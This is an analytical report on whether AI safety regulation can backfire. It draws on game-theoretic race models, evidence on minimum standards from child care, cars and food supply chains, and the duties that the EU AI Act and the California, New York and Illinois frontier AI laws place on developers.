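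In a game of average length, two safe players earn 59 units each. Two unsafe players can expect 61 in the lowest-risk group (the innovation zone), 27 in the middle group (the dilemma zone) and 7 in the highest-risk group (the compliance zone).

| Maximum risk | UNSAFE choices predicted by the evolutionary model | UNSAFE choices by participants |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.2% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 55.8% |
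| 90% | 1.9% | 56.4% |

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) report the predictions for the model's main settings in *Humans Are More Diverse*. A version with much more random behaviour fits the participants better.

The sharp change between 60 and 90 percent did not appear, although Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered a prediction that people would play more safely at 90. The rival's previous move mattered more, with the odds that a participant played UNSAFE about 2.4 times as high after the rival had done so. Participants who were behind also tended to take more risks. Both of these patterns come from exploratory analyses and need confirmation.

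I think the result casts doubt on the claim that developers need no rule when the risk is very high. More than half of choices at 90 percent risk were unsafe, even though unsafe play did much worse on average. But each participant played only one race, so nobody could copy a more successful strategy, as firms do in the model.

The experiment didn't include a regulator, but a higher risk of losing everything is somewhat like a heavier expected fine. Raising that risk from 60 to 90 percent had no visible effect. A penalty that removes the speed advantage might work better, because it would also reduce the fear of falling behind.

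Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the share of UNSAFE choices ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. These choices probably do not reflect an understanding of the race. In a separate check, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules but only 22 percent of questions about how a move changes the game's state.

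In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), copies of GPT-4o or Mistral Large played a regulator, a developer and a user. Complying lowered the developer's payoff by 0.5, and a strict regulator fined it 1.5 for not complying, so the developer had reason to comply only if it expected enforcement. Being strict lowered the regulator's payoff by either 0.5 or 5, but it received a reward for catching a violation. In single-round games, GPT-4o regulators enforced the rules more often when this reward was larger, while developers complied some of the time.

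Letting users see the regulator's reputation before deciding whether to trust the AI product encouraged trust, enforcement and safe development with GPT-4o, but trust stayed low with Mistral Large. Every game had a regulator, so the experiment can't show whether developers would have been less safe without one.

### Whose losses count

An article in The Conversation described the race results for general readers and suggested that reluctance to regulate AI may be justified in some cases. Whether it is justified depends on whether a real race is in the innovation zone, which a regulator can rarely know. Han and colleagues acknowledge that a technology's effects are hard to predict until people use it widely, and that by then the technology is hard to control.

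A regulator can have reason to use penalties without knowing which zone a race is in. In the example, a needless penalty at 20 percent risk lowers each developer's earnings by 10.6 a round, while failing to penalise at 60 percent lowers them by 20.2. A regulator who thought the two risks equally likely would expect the penalty to raise earnings.

A more serious objection is that the model defines social welfare as the developers' average earnings, so it ignores people outside the race. This remains true in an extension where a disaster also hurts the rival developer. The extension leaves both boundaries for short races unchanged, because a safe developer that has lost to an unsafe one has little left to lose.

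Suppose that each disaster costs outsiders $h$ times as much as it costs the developer that caused it. Safety is then better for society when

$$p_r>\frac{1-1/s}{1+h}.$$

With $s=1.5$, the boundary falls from 33 percent to 17 percent if outsiders lose as much as the developer, and to 3 percent if they lose ten times as much. For a catastrophe that kills many people, the innovation zone almost disappears. Benefits to outsiders from getting the technology sooner would raise the boundary.

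Harm to outsiders also reverses which of the two kinds of penalty works better. Developers decide whether to make a promise based on their own earnings, so they still don't make one when the risk is below 33 percent. If $h$ is 10, voluntary commitments give no protection at risks between 3 and 33 percent, where society would be better off if all developers were safe. A penalty on all unsafe developers would help in that range.

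The size of the innovation zone also depends on how the model accounts for time. The model averages earnings per round, so the same prize is worth 1.5 times as much if the race takes two-thirds of the time. Averaging is appropriate for firms that go straight from one race to the next. If there is only one race and we use total earnings instead, two safe developers get 5,100 each and two unsafe ones get 5,133 each, before accounting for disaster. Speed is then better for the group only if the risk of disaster is below about 0.65 percent. The race to AGI is closer to a single race, since its winner wouldn't start the same race again.

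AI development is not always a race for a single prize. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises existing models for concentrating on winner-takes-all competition and neglecting its social context. Developers sometimes cooperate on safety tests, and they could agree to share very large profits. Sharing profits would shrink the prize for winning, so developers would have less reason to cut corners on safety.

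## Minimum standards in other industries: theory and evidence

Economists debated the effects of minimum quality standards, which are legal floors on any aspect of a product, long before they applied game theory to AI. Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, found that a well-chosen standard raises welfare, meaning firms' profits plus consumers' benefit, when firms compete on price. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, found that even a mild standard lowers welfare when firms compete on quantity. Quality rises in both cases, so neither is an example of backfiring in the strict sense, though some later models are.

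### Competing on price or on quantity

In both models, two firms each choose a quality, pay to develop it, and then sell to the same consumers. Under price competition, each firm sets a price and sells to everyone who wants to buy at that price. Under quantity competition, each firm decides how much to produce and accepts whatever price sells it all.

Suppose a consumer with taste $v$ gains $vs-p$ from a product of quality $s$ at price $p$, and tastes are spread evenly from zero to $a$. Developing the product costs $\gamma s^2$. Napel and Oldehaver (2009), in *A Dynamic Perspective on Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, use these assumptions for quantity competition, but the same assumptions work equally well for price competition. Let $a^2=10$ and $\gamma=0.1$, with money in millions of pounds.

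If both firms chose a quality of 6, each would pay 3.6 to develop it. Under price competition, consumers would all buy the cheaper product, so the firms would undercut each other until they earned nothing. Under quantity competition, each would still earn $a^2s/9$, or about 6.7.

Firms that compete on price therefore have a strong reason to make their products different, so one makes a good product and the other deliberately makes a poor one. In the table, each quality floor is a third above the poor product's quality without regulation (amounts are rounded).

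| Competition and floor | Better product | Weaker product | Combined profit | Consumers' benefit | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price, no floor | 12.7 | 2.4 | 13.0 | 21.6 | 34.6 |
| Price, floor of 3.2 | 12.8 | 3.2 | 11.6 | 23.9 | 35.5 |
| Quantity, no floor | 12.6 | 4.5 | 11.1 | 20.1 | 31.2 |
| Quantity, floor of 6.0 | 12.7 | 6.0 | 8.9 | 21.6 | 30.6 |

Under price competition, the minimum standard prevents the lower-quality firm from setting its quality far below its rival's. The higher-quality firm improves its own product to widen the gap again, but only slightly, so the two products become more alike and both get cheaper relative to their quality. The share of consumers who buy rises from 79 to 80 percent. Ronnen finds that all consumers gain, including those who would have bought a product above the standard anyway.

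When firms compete on quantity, their products are closer in quality even before a minimum standard is introduced, because similarity hurts profits less. The standard mostly adds development costs. The lower-quality product becomes more expensive relative to its quality, and the share of consumers who buy falls from 73 to 72 percent. Consumers still gain overall, but the firms lose more than consumers gain. Pezzino finds a similar pattern with three firms, in which average quality rises and domestic welfare falls, although the entry of foreign firms might reverse the loss.

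According to Napel and Oldehaver, a standard makes it harder for firms that compete on quantity to sustain secret agreements to produce less and keep prices high. This benefit can outweigh the losses in the table.

AI has features of both kinds of competition. A firm that sells note-taking software can serve one more hospital at little cost, which suggests price competition. A model maker must secure chips before it can serve customers, which is closer to competition on quantity. In Tsoy's model, builders also compete on quantity, and strict minimum standards likewise raise safety but lower profits.

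### When the better firm cuts back

A minimum standard can discourage the better firm from improving its product. In *The Effects of Minimum Quality Standards*, Garella (2003) studies two firms whose customers care about brand or design as well as quality. One firm can improve its product more cheaply than the other. An improvement costs the same however many units the firm sells, so it is worth more to a firm with more customers. A standard that improves the weaker product takes customers from the better firm, which then has less reason to invest.

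In one of Garella's examples, quality costs the weaker firm twice as much as the better one. If we multiply his quality levels by 36 to get whole numbers, the better firm's best choice is

$$q_1=\frac{36-q_2}{2},$$

where $q_2$ is the weaker firm's quality. Without a floor, the qualities are 16 and 4. The better firm has two-thirds of the customers, so the average product sold has a quality of 12. A floor of 6 lowers the better firm's quality to 15 and its market share to 62.5 percent, and the average falls to 11.6.

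Any floor between 4 and 12 lowers average quality in this example, and the average is lowest, at 11.5, when the floor is 8. Judged by the average, these floors backfire in the strict sense, although the fall is at most about 4 percent and the worst product always improves. At a floor of 12 both firms sell products of quality 12, and stricter floors raise the average as long as both firms stay in the market.

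Whether average safety or the safety of the worst product matters more depends on the type of danger. If each unsafe product adds some risk to bystanders, as a car does, the average is the better measure. Ronnen argues that such effects on other people strengthen the case for a standard, but this is true only if the better firm responds as it does in his model. For deliberate misuse of AI, a standard that makes the worst product safer could help even if average safety fell.

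A floor can also discourage the better firm from doing research, even when every existing product already meets the floor. *Are "innocuous" Minimum Quality Standards really innocuous?* (Garella, 2004) models a better firm that can do research to make quality cheaper. Suppose research cuts its costs by a tenth in the example above. Without a floor, the better firm raises its quality to 19.2, and the weaker firm lowers its own from 4 to 3.4, which leaves more customers for the better firm. A floor of 4 prevents the weaker firm from lowering its quality. The better firm then raises its quality only to 18.8, and the same cost saving is worth about two-fifths less to it, so it does less research.

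This result is the closest of the older ones to the backfiring theorem of Laufer and colleagues. In both games, a floor that every product already meets makes one firm invest less because it fixes what another firm will do. Garella's firms are rivals, though, while those in the Laufer model are a supplier and its customer. Garella presents the result as a counterexample, not a general rule, and doesn't ask how much research would be best for society. McCannon's *Minimum quality standard regulation and entrepreneurial innovation* finds a related effect when innovation may fail. A standard raises the expected quality of the weaker product but can lower both the expected quality of the better one and the average.

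These results change when buyers can't see quality. In another of Garella's examples, buyers fear that either firm's attempt to improve its product might make it worse. A floor that rules this out makes buyers willing to pay more for improvements, so both firms invest more, even though neither was selling anything below the floor. If buyers are unsure only about a newcomer, the floor makes the newcomer look better and the established firm cuts its quality. A hospital that can't tell how often a notes product omits an allergy is in a similar position to these buyers, so a credible floor could raise what it will pay for safety.

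### Standards that firms see coming

A standard can affect firms before it exists. In *Minimum quality standards as a barrier to innovation* (1998), John Maxwell argued that a firm may innovate less if it expects the regulator to make its innovation the next minimum standard.

Suppose a developer can spend £3 million on a method that stops its model from inventing drug names. The method brings in an extra £5 million as long as no rival has it. But if the regulator sees that the method works and requires every developer to match it, the developer's advantage shrinks and the method brings in only an extra £2 million. A developer that expects this requirement won't develop the method, so its product will be less safe than if it had known that no standard would follow.

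This kind of backfiring would be hard to find in data. A study comparing products before and after a standard takes effect would miss it, because the damage happens earlier, when firms don't develop methods they otherwise would have.

A standard could instead give developers more reason to innovate, if they expected it to increase their profit from a new method. This would happen if rivals found the method expensive to match or had to pay its inventor for a licence. The outcome depends on how cheaply others can copy the method, and published AI safety techniques are often easier to copy than the products they protect.

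A firm may also try to influence the standard by acting early. *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards* (Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, 1998) begins with a model much like Ronnen's, in which a standard raises both firms' quality and total welfare. If the higher-quality firm can commit to a quality before the regulator decides, it induces the regulator to set a weaker standard, and welfare is lower than under the stricter standard the regulator would otherwise have chosen. The early commitment therefore reduces the benefit of regulation, but regulation does not make the product worse. This is a reason to be careful about basing a legal minimum on a leading firm's voluntary practice.

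### Child care

Child-care centres offer a good test of these theories because American states set different rules and change them at different times. The rules typically limit how many children each staff member may look after, or require staff to have a certain level of education.

Chipty and Witte (1997), in *An Empirical Investigation of Firms' Responses to Minimum Standards Regulations*, used firm-level data from a nationally representative sample of markets. They found that standards made firms more likely to leave some markets. Where standards did not drive firms out, both average and maximum quality could rise. This fits Ronnen's mechanism, since better firms that already met the standard seemed to improve to stay ahead. But where excessively high standards drove out high-quality firms, both measures could fall.

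Ronnen's model helps explain why a good firm might leave the market even though it already complies. In the price-competition example, the better firm's profit drops from 12.2 to 10.9 because its rival becomes a closer substitute. A firm that was barely covering its other costs might then close.

In the same example, a floor above about 4.8 causes a different problem by driving the weaker firm out of the market. The better firm, now a monopolist, reduces its quality slightly, from 12.7 to 12.5. The average product sold is still better than it was without a floor, but only half of consumers buy one, down from 79 percent.

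Joseph Hotz and Mo Xiao found a similar trade-off in *The Impact of Regulations on the Supply and Quality of Care in Child Care Markets* (2011). They followed individual centres and local markets over several years as states changed their rules, so they could control for lasting differences between states. Stricter rules reduced the number of centres, especially in poorer areas, but raised the quality of care, especially in richer areas. Allowing one fewer infant per staff member cut the number of centres by about a tenth.

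In the centres that remained, safety and quality did not fall below their unregulated level. But some families in poorer areas may have lost a nearby centre without getting better care. If their children moved to much worse informal care, average quality could fall even though the centres improved, just as average safety can fall when customers leave a regulated AI developer for a less safe one.

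The child-care evidence supports the claims that better AI firms may improve when a standard forces others to catch up, and that a strict standard can reduce supply. The effects are unlikely to be the same size in AI. A limit on children per carer raises the cost of caring for every child, whereas much of the cost of testing an AI model is the same however many customers use it. Small AI firms are therefore the most likely to leave the market, but their customers, unlike parents, can often switch to a distant supplier.

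### Car safety

In the mid to late 1960s, the American government required several safety features in new cars. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, these included seat belts for all occupants, dual brakes, padded instrument panels and steering columns that absorb energy in a crash.

The economist Sam Peltzman studied the results of automobile safety regulation in 1975 by relating trends in published death figures to economic and other variables. He concluded that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). He attributed this to drivers taking more risks because accidents had become less dangerous for them. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), he described the evidence as broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking.

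The AI labs in Gan's race offset safety gains in the same way, but they undo only a quarter to a third of the gain, whereas the offset in Peltzman was complete.

A complete offset leaves the total number of deaths unchanged but alters who dies. Suppose 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians die each year. New safety features cut an occupant's risk of dying in a crash by a fifth, which would lower the total from 100 to 84. If drivers then take less care and crashes of both kinds rise by 19 percent, the total returns to 100, made up of 76 occupants and 24 pedestrians. The rule has backfired for pedestrians, who face more crashes without any protection from the new features, though not for road users as a whole.

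This lets researchers test Peltzman's explanation. If drivers of safer cars take more risks, those cars should kill more pedestrians and cyclists.

In *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States*, Robertson (1981) compared vehicles under different safety rules, using data on 236,000 vehicles involved in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978 and adjusting for vehicle type and age. Cars that had to meet the federal standards had substantially fewer occupant deaths per mile. They also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, whereas Peltzman's explanation predicts more. Robertson estimated the total reduction at about 37,000 deaths.

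Robertson criticised Peltzman's data and method in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977). National death figures combine regulated and unregulated vehicles, so it is hard to tell which group accounts for a change in deaths. Graham and Garber (1984), in *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation*, re-examined Peltzman's statistical analysis and found that his result depended heavily on how he set up his equations.

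Robertson's comparison has weaknesses too. People who drive newer cars may differ from those who drive older ones in ways that adjusting for a car's age doesn't fully remove. Manufacturers might also have introduced some of the features without a law. Still, his data bear much more directly on whether drivers of regulated cars were more dangerous to others, and show no sign that these drivers were. Drivers may have offset part of the safety gain, but the claim that they offset all of it looks wrong.

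AI labs could plausibly offset more of a safety gain than drivers do. Most drivers hardly notice a better steering column, whereas a lab measures how its safety methods perform and can adjust its plans accordingly. Labs in a race are also competing for a valuable prize, which drivers are not. The car studies show that people don't automatically use up every gain in safety, but they can't show how competitors in a race would behave.

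### Food supply chains

The closest parallel to a model maker and an application builder is a supply chain in which one firm is held responsible for a hazard that another may have caused. For example, a supermarket may be held responsible for selling lettuce on which the grower left too much pesticide.

*Impact of Liability Rule on Modes of Coordination to Food Safety* (Rouviere and Latouche) studies French imports of fresh produce. From 2005, France strictly enforced a rule that makes the first firm to put a product on the French market liable for safety defects. A supermarket is therefore liable for produce it buys directly from a Spanish grower, but if it buys the same produce through a French importer, the importer is liable.

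In response, importers set up a collective body to monitor the safety of their produce. Supermarkets passed the risk from sensitive products to importers, according to a later version of the study, *Impact of Liability Rules on Modes of Coordination for Food Safety*.

The importers' response is evidence against the simplest version of the argument that regulation backfires. In the game that Laufer and colleagues analyse, the firm that bears the duty repairs whatever its supplier leaves undone and can't punish the supplier for doing less. But the French importers started checking incoming goods. A supplier that expects these checks has much less reason to leave work undone, because it may lose the sale.

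Neither supply-chain model allows for the supermarkets' response, because in both the builder stays a builder whatever the rule. French firms chose different positions in the chain according to where liability fell. An AI company might similarly let another firm put its product on the market, or license a finished application instead of adapting a model itself, so that the other firm bears the duty. Whether this reduces safety depends on whether the firm that takes on the duty can check the product and afford the damages.

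The French study is only a partial test because it concerns liability rather than a safety floor, and the liable firm is the first seller in the country, which may not be the last. It also describes how firms reorganised without measuring whether contamination rose or fell. *Uncertainty of food contamination origin and liability rules* uses a model to compare a rule that makes retailers liable with one that penalises whichever firm caused the contamination. It finds that the better rule depends on how well inspections work and how large the fines are, so the effect of liability on contamination isn't obvious.

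The US federal Produce Rule sets safety requirements for growers but not for retailers. Yet retailers have long required growers to pass safety audits by outside firms, according to the US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service. Retailers have their own reasons to care about safety, since consumers may associate unsafe food with the shop that sold it.

FreshPlaza's *Food Safety Requirements for Produce Growers* reports that retailers were likely to keep demanding audits that the rule on growers doesn't require, and to apply the same demands to all growers instead of learning the rule's finer points. Retailers therefore didn't plan to let the rule simply replace their own efforts, in the way that a floor on the model maker replaces builders' safety work in Tsoy's game. The evidence is thin, however, because it comes from interviews with nine retailers before the 2018 implementation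 and so records only their intentions. It also doesn't show what the audits achieved.

Both cases suggest that a firm facing blame or liability will often use its buying power to make suppliers safer. A large supermarket can test lettuce against a numerical limit for residues and buy from another grower if the lettuce fails. A small software firm depends on a handful of much larger model makers and has no equally simple test for whether a model will invent a drug name. The food evidence is a fair guide to software firms that can test for such errors before signing a contract, as Abridge does, but firms that can't look more like the builder in the backfiring game.

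## What AI laws require and what developers have done since

The main AI laws now in force put most of their safety duties on model developers, whereas in the backfiring theorem the law binds only the application builder. Most of these laws require developers to publish plans, report incidents or hire auditors, but let them decide how safe their models should be.

### Who has to do what

| Law | Model makers must | Application builders must | Start |
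|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Document the model; for the most capable models, also test for and reduce serious risks | – | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Agree in writing how they will help the builder comply | Manage risks and meet requirements for accuracy, robustness and security | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days | – | January 2026 |
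| New York's RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | – | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The same as in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | – | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |

Under *Article 53* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, makers of general-purpose models must tell those who build on their models what the models can and cannot do. Free and open-source models are exempt from this duty unless they pose "systemic risk", but every maker must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, models trained with more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic steps of a computer's arithmetic) normally count as posing systemic risk. Makers of systemic-risk models must also test them for dangers,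 reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their makers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Act's main safety duties for builders apply to high-risk systems, such as some medical products, and haven't started yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them. They now begin in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. Until then, apart from some bans and transparency duties, the Act's safety rules apply mainly to models.

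The three American state laws apply only to firms that train very large models. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) covers developers that use more than $10^{26}$ FLOP for one model, including any later fine-tuning. All these developers must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

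New York's amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) and Illinois's SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) also use the same two thresholds and much of the same wording. Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

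These thresholds exempt smaller developers, which could matter if customers move to them. California's legislators acknowledged that smaller firms' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future, and the state's technology department must advise every year on whether to change the definitions. The compute threshold will cover more models even if it stays the same. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed $10^{26}$ FLOP today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

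Moving abroad doesn't exempt a developer from the state laws, which cover any developer whose models people in those states can use. But a state would struggle to collect a fine from a foreign lab that has no local business and lets anyone download its models.

### The closest thing to a rule on builders alone

None of these four laws is the rule the theorem describes. Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East that his model does not measure the effect of any existing law, and that the EU's Act has requirements for both levels. The state laws bind only model makers, and in the two-firm game a floor on the model alone can't backfire.

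England's DCB0129 comes closer, since it binds only the supplier of the finished product. But it requires a written safety case instead of a numerical level, and English hospitals probably provide a tiny part of a large developer's revenue. A developer would therefore gain little by cutting its general safety work in response.

The EU's Act could also come close to meeting the theorem's conditions for smaller models once the high-risk rules start. Suppose a firm builds a high-risk medical product on a commercial model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP. The firm must meet the Act's requirements for accuracy and robustness. The model maker has to supply information and help, but the Act's rules on general-purpose models don't require it to make the model safer. If regulators set the required accuracy slightly below what such products already achieve, and the two firms fixed their revenue split in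 advance, most of the theorem's conditions would hold.

Builders that use free open-weight models face less of this danger, because the model maker gets no share of their revenue and so wasn't investing to increase it.

### Rules about work instead of safety levels

A minimum safety standard for the finished product backfires because it requires the builder to do whatever safety work the model maker leaves undone. A rule that requires a certain amount of safety work doesn't have this effect.

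In the worked example with $c_0=c_1=r=1$ and an equal revenue split, each firm adds 0.25 to the product's safety without a rule. Suppose the law makes the builder do enough testing to add at least 0.3, however safe the model already is. The model maker would still lose revenue by contributing less, because the product would be worse, so it still adds 0.25 and the product reaches 0.55. A floor of 0.55 on the product would achieve the same safety, but the model maker would add only about 0.03, and the builder would have to add the rest and make no profit.

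Most current laws are closer to a work requirement than to a floor. The European Commission's *Recital 114* describes the duties for systemic-risk models as evaluations, adversarial tests and risk-management policies. The high-risk rules mention accuracy, but developers are still waiting for the technical standards that would make such requirements concrete. The Council of the European Union cites the delay in these standards in the amendments that postponed the rules. The floor models will apply more directly once a standard sets a numerical minimum.

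A firm can respond to a work requirement by doing the work badly. The AI Alliance, an industry group, argued against New York's original bill on similar grounds. IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* reports the group's prediction that the bill would create a compliance bureaucracy and "distract from existing risk identification and mitigation efforts". This is the multitask problem again, because if the same specialists write the reports and look for dangers, more reporting can leave less time for the search. The group made its prediction before the law existed and had an interest in defeating the bill, so the prediction is a hypothesis about what firms will do rather than evidence.

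The state laws also let each developer write its own framework and then require the developer to follow it, so a developer can reduce its obligations by promising less. Michael Dickens warns that such laws may lead companies to publish toothless frameworks. For example, a developer that now promises ten tests before every release might promise only "appropriate testing" if skipping one of the ten became illegal. It might still run all ten, so a weaker framework wouldn't prove that its models had become less safe.

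The fines seem too small to change such decisions much. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest developer that has to publish a framework, $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue. In Gan's race, a lab that falls one month behind loses 2.5 percent of everything it stands to gain. A fine this small gives a developer little reason either to weaken its promises or to keep them when a rival is about to overtake it. Lawsuits by the state and bad publicity may matter more.

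An enforceable framework could in principle serve as a commitment device between rival labs, somewhat like the scheme from Han and colleagues, which penalises only developers that break a promise. But a California developer can change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so rivals can't rely on it to keep its original commitments. They do find out about the change, which could help labs that are willing to slow down only while others do.

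The frameworks don't help between a model maker and a builder, because in the two-firm game the builder is the one that would break a promise to invest more, and the state laws don't require builders to promise anything.

### What developers have done

It is easiest to observe whether developers publish safety frameworks, but this is weak evidence of the laws' effect. According to SB 53, the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily by September 2025, although not all of them gave consistent or sufficient information, so the law mostly made an existing practice mandatory. To detect a change, researchers would have to compare each developer's commitments before and after the law, and whether the developer kept them.

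Outside reviews should become easier to track. Since January 2026, large developers have had to state in their California reports how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks. A developer can comply by stating that none were involved, and voluntary reports from earlier years may not be comparable to the new ones.

The Illinois audits will provide more detail from 2028. The auditor will check whether a developer follows its framework and has proper internal controls, and the developer must publish the report with some redactions. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, though the payment can't depend on the findings and neither may have a financial interest in the other. An audit of this kind could find no fault with a developer that follows an undemanding framework.

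Staffing, computing power and testing time would be the best measures for testing the game-theoretic models, since these are what firms choose in those models. SB 53 doesn't list any of them among the contents of the public reports it requires. Large developers also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their AI models internally, but these are confidential. In Gan's baseline, labs spend 5 percent of their compute on safety, but that figure is assumed rather than measured.

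Companies sometimes publish figures voluntarily. OpenAI's count of the model outputs that physicians have reviewed shows substantial effort on health. But the count can't show whether a law led OpenAI to do more or less, because it is the company's own running total, has no figure for an earlier year, and covers a use in which paying customers notice mistakes.

Delays are easier to observe. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East that the company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models from everyone. The order clearly changed what the company did, but it restricted access and didn't require safety work. Laufer adds that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, launched Kimi K3 some weeks after the order and later let anyone download the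 model's weights. These events don't show that Moonshot was responding to the order, but they do illustrate how a rule on one developer leaves others free to continue.

Anthropic's recent training delay was voluntary. It came after SB 53 took effect, but also while the company was campaigning for new federal rules, so it is hard to attribute to any law.

None of this evidence shows whether regulation caused developers to spend more or less on safety. Even with good spending data, simply comparing the years before and after a law would be misleading, because developers' models became much more capable over the same period, which gave them other reasons to spend more on safety. Each state law also covers all the largest developers, so there is no similar group of unregulated firms to compare them with. Firms just below the $500 million threshold could serve as a comparison, but they are few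 and differ from the largest labs in many other ways.

The EU's postponed rules offer a better opportunity because builders of some high-risk systems must comply eight months before others. If researchers start recording builders' testing budgets and error rates now, they could see whether the first group improves before the second. This comparison would work less well for model makers, because the same general-purpose model may serve both groups. Researchers would have to judge a model maker's response by the quality of its models, measured by the errors that builders find before adding their own checks.

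### What the contracts have to cover

The backfiring result depends on how a builder pays for a model, so contracts matter as much as legal duties. Under *Article 25* in the European Commission's consolidated text, the builder of a high-risk system and its model supplier must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the builder needs to comply. Open-source suppliers have this duty too if they supply a general-purpose model. The Commission's AI Office may publish template contract terms, but firms won't have to use them.

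The article doesn't require the price to depend on safety, so the firms could still agree on a fixed revenue share before the model maker invests. But information and access for testing could help a builder tell a safe model from an unsafe one before it signs. The builder could then refuse the worse model or demand a lower price, and in Tsoy's game this is what keeps the model maker investing. The EU's documentation rules may therefore reduce the risk of backfiring without setting any safety level for the model.

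Real supply chains make this harder. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, notes that many builders access a model through a cloud company and have no contract with its maker. A firm may also build on a product such as Microsoft's Copilot, whose provider may not have full information about the OpenAI model inside it. An AI agent might call a search engine whose operator doesn't know it has become part of a high-risk system.

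Schnurr also warns that suppliers may refuse to serve high-risk uses if the duty to share information is too uncertain or demanding. Companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or gave input to the series in which his paper appeared, and some of them would bear this duty. The risk is still plausible, because if a careful model maker withdrew from medical uses and a less careful one stayed, builders would have to start from a worse model.

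Article 25 also determines who is responsible as the provider when a product changes hands. If a firm turns a general-purpose chatbot into a high-risk medical tool, it takes over the provider's duties for that tool. The chatbot's original provider must share documentation, describe known failures and give access for testing. But it can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and a single line in its terms of use might be enough. French supermarkets similarly avoided liability for risky produce by buying it through importers.

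Adapting a model rarely makes a builder responsible for the model itself. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute, and even then the builder only has to document its changes.

Article 25 covers the help that one firm gives another and leaves compensation for people harmed by a product to private contracts and other laws. Illinois's new law lets the state impose penalties but gives injured people no right to sue, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). How much a model maker stands to lose from a carelessly built model therefore depends largely on terms that firms negotiate in private.

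### Whether weak laws lead to stronger ones

A law that does little for safety today could still matter if it changes what legislators do next. Supporters hope that modest laws will get politicians used to regulating AI and build the expertise for stricter rules. Others fear that politicians will consider the problem solved. Dickens looked briefly for evidence and found it inconclusive, since some weak laws led to strong ones and others did not. The most rigorous work he found was a 1983 meta-analysis by Beaman and colleagues on whether agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one. The results were mixed, and sometimes the effect was the reverse. How individuals respond to requests is also weak evidence of how legislatures behave.

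Recent American laws give some support to both sides. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as a stricter version of SB 53. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a tougher bill than California's. It prohibited developers from deploying models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). Critical harm included the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, according to the National Law Review. This prohibition was the closest any of the three states came to a safety floor, although it didn't set a numerical threshold for unreasonable risk.

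The final law doesn't include the ban. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and she signed it only after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended version is much closer to California's law, and its maximum fines are a tenth of the original ones. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the changes to a clash between technology industry pressure and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules.

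Dickens argues that supporting SB 53 or the RAISE Act has little downside, because neither was competing with a stronger bill. New York's experience suggests that a weak law in one state can compete with a stronger bill in another, since California's SB 53 gave New York's governor a milder model to copy. But without that model she might have vetoed the RAISE Act, as California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, and New York would have had no such law.

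Illinois moved in the opposite direction by adding annual audits to the same model. The bill passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it, according to the Daily Herald. Working from an existing law probably made agreement easier, though legislators may have become worried enough about AI by 2026 to require audits without one.

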